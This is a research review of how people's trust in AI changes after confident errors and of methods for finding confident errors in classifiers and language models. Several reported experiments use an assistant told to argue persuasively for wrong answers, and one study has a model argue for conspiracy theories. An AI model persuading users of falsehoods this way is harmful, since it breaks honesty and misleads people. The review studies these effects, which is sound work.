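| Confident errors | Change in average bet (cents) | Gain per round (cents) | Total gain (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.3 | 207 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.8 | 188 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 193 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 158 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 3.7 | 147 |
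| 9 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 118 |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets (p = 0.24). Bets stopped falling after five errors, but gains kept falling because players became worse at telling when the AI was right. Up to round 40, players who had seen no confident errors judged 92% of rounds correctly, compared with 72% for those who had seen nine.

This distrust was reasonable, because by round 15 players in the five-error group had seen five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% or more and, on average, two or three right ones. But they were poor at noticing that the AI had become reliable again. Over the next 45 rounds they saw about 12 more answers at that level of confidence, all of them right, yet in the last 20 rounds they still bet about 1.5 cents less than players who had seen no confident errors.

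Confident errors on one type of question also reduced trust in the other type. When only the maths or only the trivia questions included confident errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. A developer who fixes a fault in one subject may therefore still lose users' trust in the others.

### Winning trust back

Most experiments on repairing trust use robots, and the failures are often botched tasks rather than confident wrong answers. Still, these experiments suggest that an explanation helps. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust scores dropped after a robot broke people's trust, then recovered by the end to 7.89 among people who received an explanation and 6.21 among people who did not. Each condition had only 19 participants.

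*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that after a robot apologised, people felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered. According to the research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise can damage trust more than a simpler attempt at repair would have. A chatbot that apologises for an invented source, promises to be careful and then invents another may well lose more trust than one that simply corrects the mistake, though these robot studies did not test that.

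### When nobody tells them

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed the feedback, so participants weren't told after each question whether they had got it right. In five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong, and gave some participants access to its answers.

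The table compares people with and without AI advice. In the rows marked "paid", a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" earned nothing.

| Study | People in study | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2, unpaid | 812 | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, paid | | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
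| 3, unpaid | 843 | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, paid | | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 853 | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, paid | | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In Studies 1 to 3, participants chose whether to ask for advice. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the effect was about the same.

The advice replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the unpaid part of Study 3, people without AI answered about 40% of the questions wrong, and people with AI about 87%. Roughly 30 points of that increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the remaining 17 from people who would otherwise have been right.

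Only Study 2 measured participants' confidence in their own answers. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Some of the gap arises because people without AI said "I don't know" more often and presumably reported little confidence when they did. But even if they had reported zero confidence every time they said it, the unpaid group without AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions it did answer.

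Payment helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often (in Study 3, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), got more questions right when advice was available, and in Studies 3 and 4 said "I don't know" somewhat more often. They still did badly. Under Study 3's payment rule, they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Without payment, wrong answers carried no penalty, so offering any answer was at least as good as admitting ignorance, just as it is for a language model on an ordinary benchmark. With payment, answering made sense for anyone who thought their chance of being right was above 50%, and participants with AI estimated theirs at about 74%. Their decision to answer was therefore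 consistent with their confidence, but they were too confident because they had relied on a system that deserved very little confidence.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the study also can't show how people behave when advice is usually right. The newer models they checked, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly.

Another set of experiments linked misleading arguments to higher trust in AI. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it. This difference between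 groups doesn't show that a falsehood raised anyone's trust above its starting level, and people may simply prefer an assistant that takes an intriguing idea seriously. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs.

### The same assistant with and without feedback

The betting game and the film quiz differ in many ways besides feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide a much better test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, because they varied feedback within one design. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of these with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a given answer as persuasively as it could. The assistant conveyed confidence through its wording and arguments, not through a number. In the first four conversations, it argued either for the right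 answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

Experiment 3, the strictest version, randomly assigned people to receive feedback or no feedback. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant could succeed only by persuading them to abandon a correct answer they felt sure of. The table shows how often it did.

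| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's track record mattered a great deal when participants received feedback, but made no significant difference when they didn't. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times still changed almost half of the participants' minds.

People without feedback still noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But rejecting a wrong answer didn't make them more suspicious of the next one. Without confirmation, they apparently treated each disagreement as a separate case and drew no conclusion about the assistant.

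Undetected confident errors left trust at its high starting level rather than increasing it. In the no-feedback experiment that preceded this one, the assistant persuaded about 90% of people on the last question regardless of its record, and its success didn't change systematically from one conversation to the next.

### What feedback costs

Feedback can also make people reject good advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify American cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for one group, so it was calibrated on average, and 80% for another. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then did 30 more without feedback.

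In the first experiment, participants had no feedback during practice either. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence, and the group trusted it about as much as other people trusted the calibrated one. The group accepted more wrong advice, with a misuse rate of 41% against 28% for people with the calibrated AI. Using the AI raised the group's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for people with the calibrated AI.

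The second experiment added feedback on every practice photograph and a statement that the AI was overconfident. Of 42 people, 31 recognised the problem, and the misuse rate was 32%. But the rate at which people rejected good advice was higher, at 80% against 73%, and accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the gain without feedback. Participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. They knew the AI made mistakes but couldn't tell which photographs it had got wrong.

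*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people on seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. An assistant running on GPT-4o gave the right answer to some and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first study, participants consulted the assistant on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. On puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, participants with access to it got 31.5% right, compared with 45.8% for people who had no assistant. Access to the assistant still raised overall confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers grew.

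In a later study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the people looking at photographs had become more suspicious of both. One likely reason is that a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer. Another is the payment, whose effect the study can't separate from that of the feedback. The paid group was also much better at solving puzzles without the assistant (64% against 42%), which suggests they were thinking harder.

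### Fluency, explanations and warnings

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by how it is presented. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues showed some participants a bare statement of the assistant's answer instead of a conversation. The statement changed people's minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for the conversation. Since the assistant was always wrong on that last question, its additional arguments made the error more convincing and led few people to notice it.

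A friendly manner may have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), from Penn State University, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

People also overestimate what a model knows. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research that compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. Users who saw the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. In another experiment the paper describes, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources, or inconsistencies in the explanation, reduced reliance on the wrong ones. Displaying a confidence score can bring users' trust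 closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions, because they still can't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

A general warning is the easiest substitute for feedback, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations lowered the perceived accuracy of invented content without significantly affecting that of genuine content. This is the ideal result, but the experiment measured ratings of texts, not decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about health information from language models. Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who saw a warning and 3.13 among those who did not, but both groups were about equally confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI. Jones and colleagues told all their participants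 that the AI advisor "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Without feedback, the advisor still persuaded about nine in ten of them on questions they were unsure about.

### Where the explanation falls short

Learning about errors explains most of these results, but not all. In Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues gave people feedback after every conversation, yet an assistant that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. The difference from the 21% in Experiment 3 is probably due to the questions. Participants in Experiment 1 had little confidence in their own answers to the fifth question (21% on average), so even a discredited adviser could sway them. People who know nothing about a subject may keep accepting answers from a source they know is poor because they have no better answer of their own.

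Learning that a system was wrong also doesn't tell people why. After four revealed errors, participants rated an honest mistake and a deliberate attempt to mislead as about equally likely, although the assistant had been told to mislead them. The reason matters because a system that makes mistakes about physics may still be reliable on history, while one that is trying to mislead may not be reliable on anything.

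People also react differently to different advisers. In Experiment 4, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another person. GPT-5's success rate was 55% when its record was half wrong and 90% when its record was entirely correct. The record made no significant difference for the human advisers (45% and 51%). Older research on how people judge each other's advice may therefore be a poor guide to how they judge a chatbot's.

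The experiments have limits. The betting game grouped its confident errors together, while real ones are usually scattered among right answers, where they may be easier to forgive or forget. Players learned the truth within seconds and finished in about seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that trust or mistrust may fade when people use a system only occasionally. In the film quiz, the advice was almost never right. The assistant in the conversations was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot. None of these experiments shows how often people would have checked an answer elsewhere, because Jones and colleagues excluded participants who did so and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record it.

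### Who finds out at work

Professionals should be harder to mislead than the students and online volunteers in most of these experiments, because they know more about their subject and have more to lose. But expertise doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. Experts caught only 44% of the errors planted in ratings of teaching videos.

The more important difference may be how and when professionals find out whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, and that feedback on financial or career advice can take years. Even then, the outcome has many causes, so people may not be able to trace a bad result to the adviser. Some questions never get a clear answer.

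Whether users lose trust in a system after a wrong output therefore depends on how easily somebody else can check that output. Anyone with a fixture list could discover that Copilot had invented a football match. Omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study, are much harder to detect, because a doctor may never learn what a missing test would have found. The most harmful errors may thus be the least likely to damage a system's reputation.

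### After a long run of right answers

If people lose trust when they see errors, they may also gain it when they see right answers, which would make a later confident error more dangerous. Experiment 3 supports this. After giving four right answers, the assistant talked 67% of the people who had been told those answers were right out of a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 38% of those who hadn't been told (about 50 people in each group). Feedback therefore made people more vulnerable to a single error from a good assistant, even though it protected them from a bad one.

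Experiment 1 supports the same conclusion. When the assistant argued for a false answer on the last question, it succeeded in 23 of 24 cases after four right answers, and in 15 of 21 after a mixed record. These samples are small, and Experiment 4 only partly supports the idea that trust grows with use. The success rate of a consistently right model rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the change was not significant. A comparison that adjusted for how often the model was arguing for the truth found a larger rise, from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

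A good record therefore seems to make each error more harmful, but accurate systems don't necessarily do more harm overall. If the rates from Experiment 1 are right, people would accept about 36 errors per 100 answers from an assistant that is wrong half the time, and about one from an assistant that is wrong once in 100. People are more likely to accept each of the second assistant's errors, but it makes far fewer of them. The comparison is much closer between two very accurate systems, because a small improvement in accuracy could lead people to stop doing checks that had caught many of the remaining errors.

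Accurate systems also give people few errors to learn from. In the betting game, five confident errors in a row clearly affected bets, but a single one had no significant effect. Suppose that users of systems C and D each accept 20 confident answers a day and later learn the truth about one in ten of them. If 3% of C's confident answers are wrong, its users would discover their fifth error after about 1,700 answers, or 83 days. If 0.5% of D's are wrong, its users would need 10,000 answers, or 500 days. Errors that far apart would probably reduce trust less than five in a row, so D's users may never become wary enough to catch the next one.

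## Searching for confident errors in classifiers

Users of system D would need about 500 days to discover five of its confident errors, so a developer who wants to fix them sooner has to search for them. Researchers have mostly tested such searches on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. A search can work very well if the errors share a feature that a person or a program can detect before knowing the right answer. It is less clear how often errors share such a feature, because in many of the experiments the researchers planted it themselves.

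### Why ordinary sampling misses them

Checking a random sample is a slow way to find a classifier's confident errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) illustrates this with a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. Of 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. The missed page may never be found otherwise, because usually nobody reports such pages, whereas cardholders report fraud that a bank's software misses.

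Uncertainty sampling is more efficient at finding errors in general. The reviewer labels the cases in which the classifier is least confident, because most errors are there. But this excludes confident errors by design, so with system D it would find the 460 less confident errors and none of the 40 confident ones.

A common compromise is stratified sampling, which divides the confidence scale into equal bands and takes the same number of cases from each. This guarantees some confident cases, but most of the errors it finds still come from the low-confidence bands.

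### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a paid game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page it misclassified. Trusted judges decided what each page contained.

In the first version, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a judge, so they couldn't tell which of their ideas were working. The researchers then showed them the classifier's verdict immediately and gave them provisional points, which turned into cash once a judge confirmed the error. But workers now looked for harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech, because these were much easier to find than hate speech that it missed. Some also submitted random pages and claimed the classifier was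 wrong about all of them.

The researchers therefore split the task in two. One group of workers looked for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and the other for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly recognised as offensive, so workers had less to gain from cheating. The researchers also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a mistake made at close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made at 75%.

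Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with stratified sampling on two classifiers. The adult-content classifier misclassified more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 16% of the pages in the stratified sample. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. The classifier had labelled a quarter of the errors from the game harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample were near misses. For hate speech, that is about one fully confident error per 15 submissions.

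The comparison probably makes the game look more effective than it was. Workers saw how the classifier labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it, so the 27% figure probably leaves out pages they tried and dropped. The figure also measures how good people are at finding errors, not how often the classifier makes them.

The researchers then tested whether the errors followed patterns. Using only pages from the game, they trained a new model to distinguish the offensive pages the classifier had missed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The model did well on pages outside its training data, which would be unlikely if each error were unrelated to the others. A model trained on errors from the game did poorly on errors from the stratified sample, and vice versa, so the two methods had found different kinds of error. However, some of the pattern may come from the workers, since being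 paid 50 cents for a page gave them a reason to look for similar ones.

The game works better with web pages than with pictures, because people can't easily produce a photograph on request. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a public contest at Google that avoided this problem by having people search an existing image collection. Contestants earned points when human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models.

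### Searching with a bandit algorithm

In Beat the Machine, people do all the searching. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of cases and asked people only for the right answers. Their main example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Fur colour perfectly separates the cats from the dogs in these photographs, so the classifier can rely on it and ignore whiskers and noses. It will then label white dogs "cat" with high confidence.

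The search starts from all the inputs that the classifier has put in one critical category, such as "cat", with confidence above a threshold. A program sorts these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. A person then labels one input at a time. The utility of labelling input x is

u(x) = e(x) − γ × cost(x)

Here e(x) is 1 if x is a confident error and 0 otherwise, cost(x) is the effort of labelling x on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight given to effort. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and cost(x) to 1 for every photograph. Finding an error gained 0.8 and labelling a correct prediction lost 0.2, so searching a group gained more than it lost only if more than a fifth of its members were errors.

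A bandit algorithm decides which group to try next. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: a gambler with several machines to choose from has to weigh the one that has paid best so far against others that might pay more. The algorithm takes one input from each group and after that always picks the group i with the highest value of

average utility of group i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of labels so far and nᵢ is the number from group i. The second term is large for groups that the search has hardly tried. Because labelling gradually uses up a group, the algorithm also gives older results less weight. A result from when a group had 90 unlabelled members counts two-thirds as much once only 60 are left.

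Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs and on three collections of text. They used entropy to measure how the confident errors were spread across the method's groups. Entropy is lower when more of the errors fall in a few groups, and it was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The full method also gained more utility than random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two methods that picked the inputs least like the training data. Compared with other bandit algorithms using the same groups, it did best on three datasets and slightly worse than one algorithm on the fourth. On the photographs, it used few labels on a group of white cats, which the classifier could already recognise, and kept labelling white chihuahuas until none were left.

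### The clustering assumption

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method depends on two assumptions. Confident errors must occur in clusters rather than at random, and the available features must distinguish them from other inputs. A search without information about fur colour, for instance, might never group the white dogs together.

How much grouping helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose System D's 8,000 confident answers fall into 40 groups of 200. If all 40 confident errors are in one group, labelling ten answers from every group has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Labelling the rest of that group then finds the others, for a total of 590 labels. But if every group contains one error, no group stands out, and 590 labels will find about three errors, the same as random sampling.

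The experiments show that the search works when errors cluster, but they don't show how often errors cluster. For three of the four datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the clusters by removing whole subgroups, such as dogs that weren't black, from the training data. The fourth is closer to a natural failure, since they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. Their confidence threshold was only 0.65, so users might have checked many of the "confident" errors.

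### Which errors are worth finding

The utility formula gives the same reward for a new kind of error as for a near copy of the last one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that this matters in practice. On a classifier that had never seen a black cat in training, the first five errors from the bandit approach were nearly all photographs of similar-looking tabbies near a cage. Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how much of the data it covers:

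coverage = Σ confidence(x) × similarity of x to the nearest error found

The sum runs over all the confident predictions x. An error of a different kind adds a lot to the total, unlike a second tabby by a cage, which adds almost nothing. A search that aimed for coverage scored 24% to 46% higher on this measure than the bandit search. On average, it got 61% of the coverage that a similar search could achieve if it knew every error in advance. Part of the gain over the bandit search is to be expected, because that search was not designed to maximise coverage.

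Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a problem with this measure. On Bansal and Weld's own datasets, labelling the least confident predictions above the threshold achieved more coverage than the coverage search did. The measure gives credit for errors that resemble confident predictions, even if the errors themselves are barely above the threshold, where errors are easiest to find.

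They also object to counting every error above a threshold as a discovery. If a classifier is 70% confident, it should be wrong 30% of the time, so finding such errors at that rate reveals nothing new. They propose comparing the number of errors with the number that the classifier's confidence predicts:

standardized discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

where the sum runs over all the labelled cases. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 random answers to which systems C and D gave 0.995 confidence. The confidence predicts five errors. D makes about five, for a ratio of 1, and C makes about 30, for a ratio of 6.

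The ratio is good at exposing overconfidence, but a high ratio doesn't show that a search method works. C's ratio is 6 without any special search, so a search method deserves credit only if it beats random sampling on the same system. Errors can still be harmful when the ratio is 1.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, designed a search to raise this ratio. For each image, a program looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier switch its answer. It then compares the size of that change with the typical size for predictions at the same confidence. Predictions that flip unusually easily are suspect, so a person labels those images first. The method only requires running the classifier many times on altered images, not knowing how it works.

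On cat and dog photographs, this search found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels, and at more than twice the expected rate after 50. The bandit and coverage searches, random sampling and uncertainty sampling all found errors at close to the expected rate. Bennette and colleagues had applied temperature scaling to the classifier beforehand, so general overconfidence can't easily explain the result. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur, or dogs on light backgrounds, that the classifier had labelled as cats. The search found fewer errors in total than uncertainty sampling, but the classifier's confidence gave less reason to expect them. All the methods spread their labels about equally widely over the images, which weakens the case for a special coverage measure.

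### Contradicting the classifier's rules

All of these automated searches choose from a fixed collection, so they can't find a kind of error that the collection doesn't contain. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined them with the open-ended approach of Beat the Machine. A program first learns short rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad". A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the classifier misclassified it, the worker reports the error. If not, the worker tries to edit the review so that its true meaning changes but the rule still applies. For example, the worker could change "the best comedy of the year" to "not the best comedy of the year".

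With the workers' effort deducted, this method gained 67.5% more utility than the bandit search on film reviews, 32.1% more on food reviews and 68.5% more on text messages. The rules accounted for most of the gain on the food reviews and text messages, where workers did much worse without them. They made little difference on the film reviews, where their precision was only 61%. Vandenhof and Law also used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well.

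An edited review proves that the classifier can fail in a certain way, but real users may never write reviews like that. A developer who wants to protect them would still need to look for the same pattern in ordinary data.

### Ranking every prediction

The searches so far use each new label to decide where to look next, or follow a fixed order that ignores past errors. *FALCON-Discover* instead learns from a batch of labelled predictions and then ranks all the new ones, so that a reviewer can work down from the top. It looks for conflict between three kinds of signal:

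- **Certainty** is how confident the classifier is.
- **Local support** is how close a case is to the training data, and whether the most similar training examples agree on the answer.
- **Stability** is how little the prediction moves when the program blends the case with its neighbours, shifting it 10%, 20% or 30% of the way towards them.

The reasoning is that a confident prediction with weak support or poor stability is especially likely to be wrong. The main version trains a simple model to combine the signals, and another uses stability alone.

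The measure of success is the share of all confident errors that appear near the top of the ranking:

Capture@α = confident errors in the top α of the ranking / all confident errors

Capture@20 is the share of confident errors that a reviewer finds by checking the top 20% of all predictions. A random ranking would average 20%. The paper tested the method on seven datasets with two possible answers per case and a confidence threshold of 0.90. The table shows Capture@20 in percent for the best earlier method and the best version of the new one, and the range that contained 95% of the scores from random selections.

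| Dataset | Earlier method | New method | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 | 73 | 13–27 |
| Bank Marketing | 21 | 74 | 12–29 |
| MiniBooNE | 31 | 67 | 15–25 |
| Nomao | 65 | 73 | 14–27 |
| Spambase | 47 | 44 | 12–29 |
| Magic Telescope | 8 | 22 | 11–32 |
| Phoneme | 51 | 33 | 9–33 |

The gains on the first three datasets are large. On Adult, which had an average of 117 confident errors per test, the new method put 84 of them in the top fifth and the earlier method put 11. On Magic Telescope, the new method was no better than chance. Phoneme had too few confident errors to support a conclusion either way, and the 95% interval for the difference between the methods runs from 67 percentage points worse to 33 points better.

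The paper presents these results as evidence that confident errors gather in compact regions where confidence, support and stability conflict. Its checks suggest a simpler explanation for the three datasets with the best results. A version trained only on the certainty signals captured 80% of the confident errors on average, compared with 72% for the full method. When there are only two possible answers, all the certainty signals are calculated from the confidence score, so this version used no other information about a case.

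Ranking predictions from highest confidence to lowest captured less than 3% on those datasets, because predictions at 0.99 are rarely wrong. A trained model can learn to put predictions just above 0.90 first. A well-calibrated classifier would make most of its confident errors there, since it is wrong one time in ten at 0.90 and one time in 100 at 0.99. The errors may therefore have similar confidence scores but little else in common. A reviewer could get much of the benefit of a trained model by starting just above the 0.90 threshold and working upwards.

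Support and stability carry some information. Without the certainty signals, the method still captured 37% of the confident errors on average, clearly more than a random selection. On Nomao and Spambase, the version that used stability alone did best. But even these results may partly reflect confidence, because predictions near 0.90 are probably easier to shift than those near 0.99. On Adult, the region that held 74% of the confident errors had an average support score of 0.95 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confident errors occur where support is weak. About 97% of the predictions in that region were right, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 30 of them to find one error.

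*ShiftGuard* (2026) also found that adding a measure of distance from the training data was no better than confidence alone at detecting an image classifier's errors. A possible explanation, which the paper suggests but does not test, is that a well-trained network is most confident about inputs close to the centre of a category, so distance adds little information beyond confidence.

### When errors have little in common

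*Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) points out that a search that concentrates on promising groups will miss confident errors scattered elsewhere. Its method examines every confident prediction. People describe each image in words, and a program compares the images most alike according to these descriptions with those most alike according to the classifier. A large difference between the two suggests an error, for example when a classifier that has never seen an aeroplane labels one "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

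Han and colleagues report that adding the errors to the training data improved the classifier and lowered its confidence in its remaining mistakes. But their experiment used five people's descriptions of each image, and these usually name the object. Collecting them would take at least as much work as labelling every image, which would find the errors without a search. They also created the errors themselves by leaving three of six categories out of the first training set.

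Even when a program finds a group with many errors, people may not be able to tell what its members share, which makes the errors much harder to fix. If the description is "white dogs", for example, a developer can collect more photographs of white dogs. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to describe such groups and warned them that some might be noisy or match no coherent concept. *HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which methods that cluster failures first and describe them afterwards often had difficulty producing coherent groups. It therefore labels images with visible attributes first, then looks for combinations with many errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also builds its groups from concepts that people can understand, and reports that most members of a group share the same underlying fault.

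Some confident errors belong to no group. The few that distorted the rankings in the study by Traub and colleagues were on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, and finding one gives little help in finding the next. A search that removes the systematic errors can therefore leave isolated ones in place. Searching is also harder for language models, because an open-ended question doesn't come with a fixed list of features to sort by.

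## Searching for confident errors in language models

Searching language models for confident errors raises three problems that mostly did not arise with classifiers. A classifier gives each answer one confidence score, while free text carries several signals of confidence, which often conflict. Most searches of classifiers used a fixed collection of inputs, but people can ask a language model anything. Checking whether an answer is correct also takes more work. Anyone can label a photograph of a dog in a second, but a paragraph of advice contains many claims, and an expert may have to look up each one.

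Researchers have made the search manageable by asking models short factual questions with known answers. Some then look for harmless changes to the question that turn a model's right answer into a wrong one.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

A wrong answer given with high certainty may simply mean that the model learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger failure, in which a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty when the prompt changes slightly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, built this into a classification of hallucinations along two axes, knowledge and certainty:

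| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model can't answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested whether a model could answer a question by collecting six of its answers, one made of the most probable tokens and five generated with some randomness. They counted the model as able to answer if all six matched the answer key, and as unable if none did. They set aside the remaining questions, which were no more than about 5% of the total. The three main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, could answer about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions, a harder set.

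The researchers then put the known questions after a new opening. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used two openings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students who need only a pass mark and contains deliberate typos, so it arguably invites a careless answer. *HACK* added plainer openings, such as a request for accurate answers, and had people confirm that a sample of the most realistic ones sounded neutral.

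The models now answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model and the opening. Asking for the truth did not help. After the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama's answer for Greenland's national animal changed from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one sample question and answer instead of three, so the wording may not explain every failure.

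Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions a model had the knowledge to answer were made with high certainty, across all three measures, both question sets, and the basic and instruction-tuned versions of the three models. On Natural Questions, the basic Mistral model made roughly four confident errors per 100 questions it could answer.

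*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* sets a lower bar for "high certainty" than the term suggests. It places each threshold where it best separates right answers from wrong ones. In one of the Mistral tests, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5, so a user who checks every answer below 0.9 would check many of the errors counted as high-certainty. Confident errors were a bigger problem after instruction tuning, when about a fifth of Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

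Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt styles and found that a model's high-certainty errors overlapped far more than random selections of its errors did (41% against 14% for Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability). A developer who finds one such error can therefore expect to see it again under other wordings.

### Fixes that work only on average

*HACK* also introduced a measure of whether a fix reaches these errors:

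CM-Score = high-certainty errors made despite knowledge that the fix stops / all such errors

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on questions it can answer, ten of them with high certainty. If a fix stops two of those ten and 85 of the other 90, it stops 87% of the errors, but its CM-Score is only 0.2.

Among the fixes that Simhi and colleagues tested, methods that abstain when certainty is low did well overall but much worse on CM-Score. This is partly to be expected, because these methods detect low certainty and CM-Score covers errors made with high certainty. Prompts telling the model to reflect on its answer had the lowest CM-Scores. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal state, did best, and training them on extra high-certainty errors raised their scores by a further one to five percentage points. A system that refused every question would get a perfect CM-Score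 of 1, so the researchers also reported how well each method preserved right answers.

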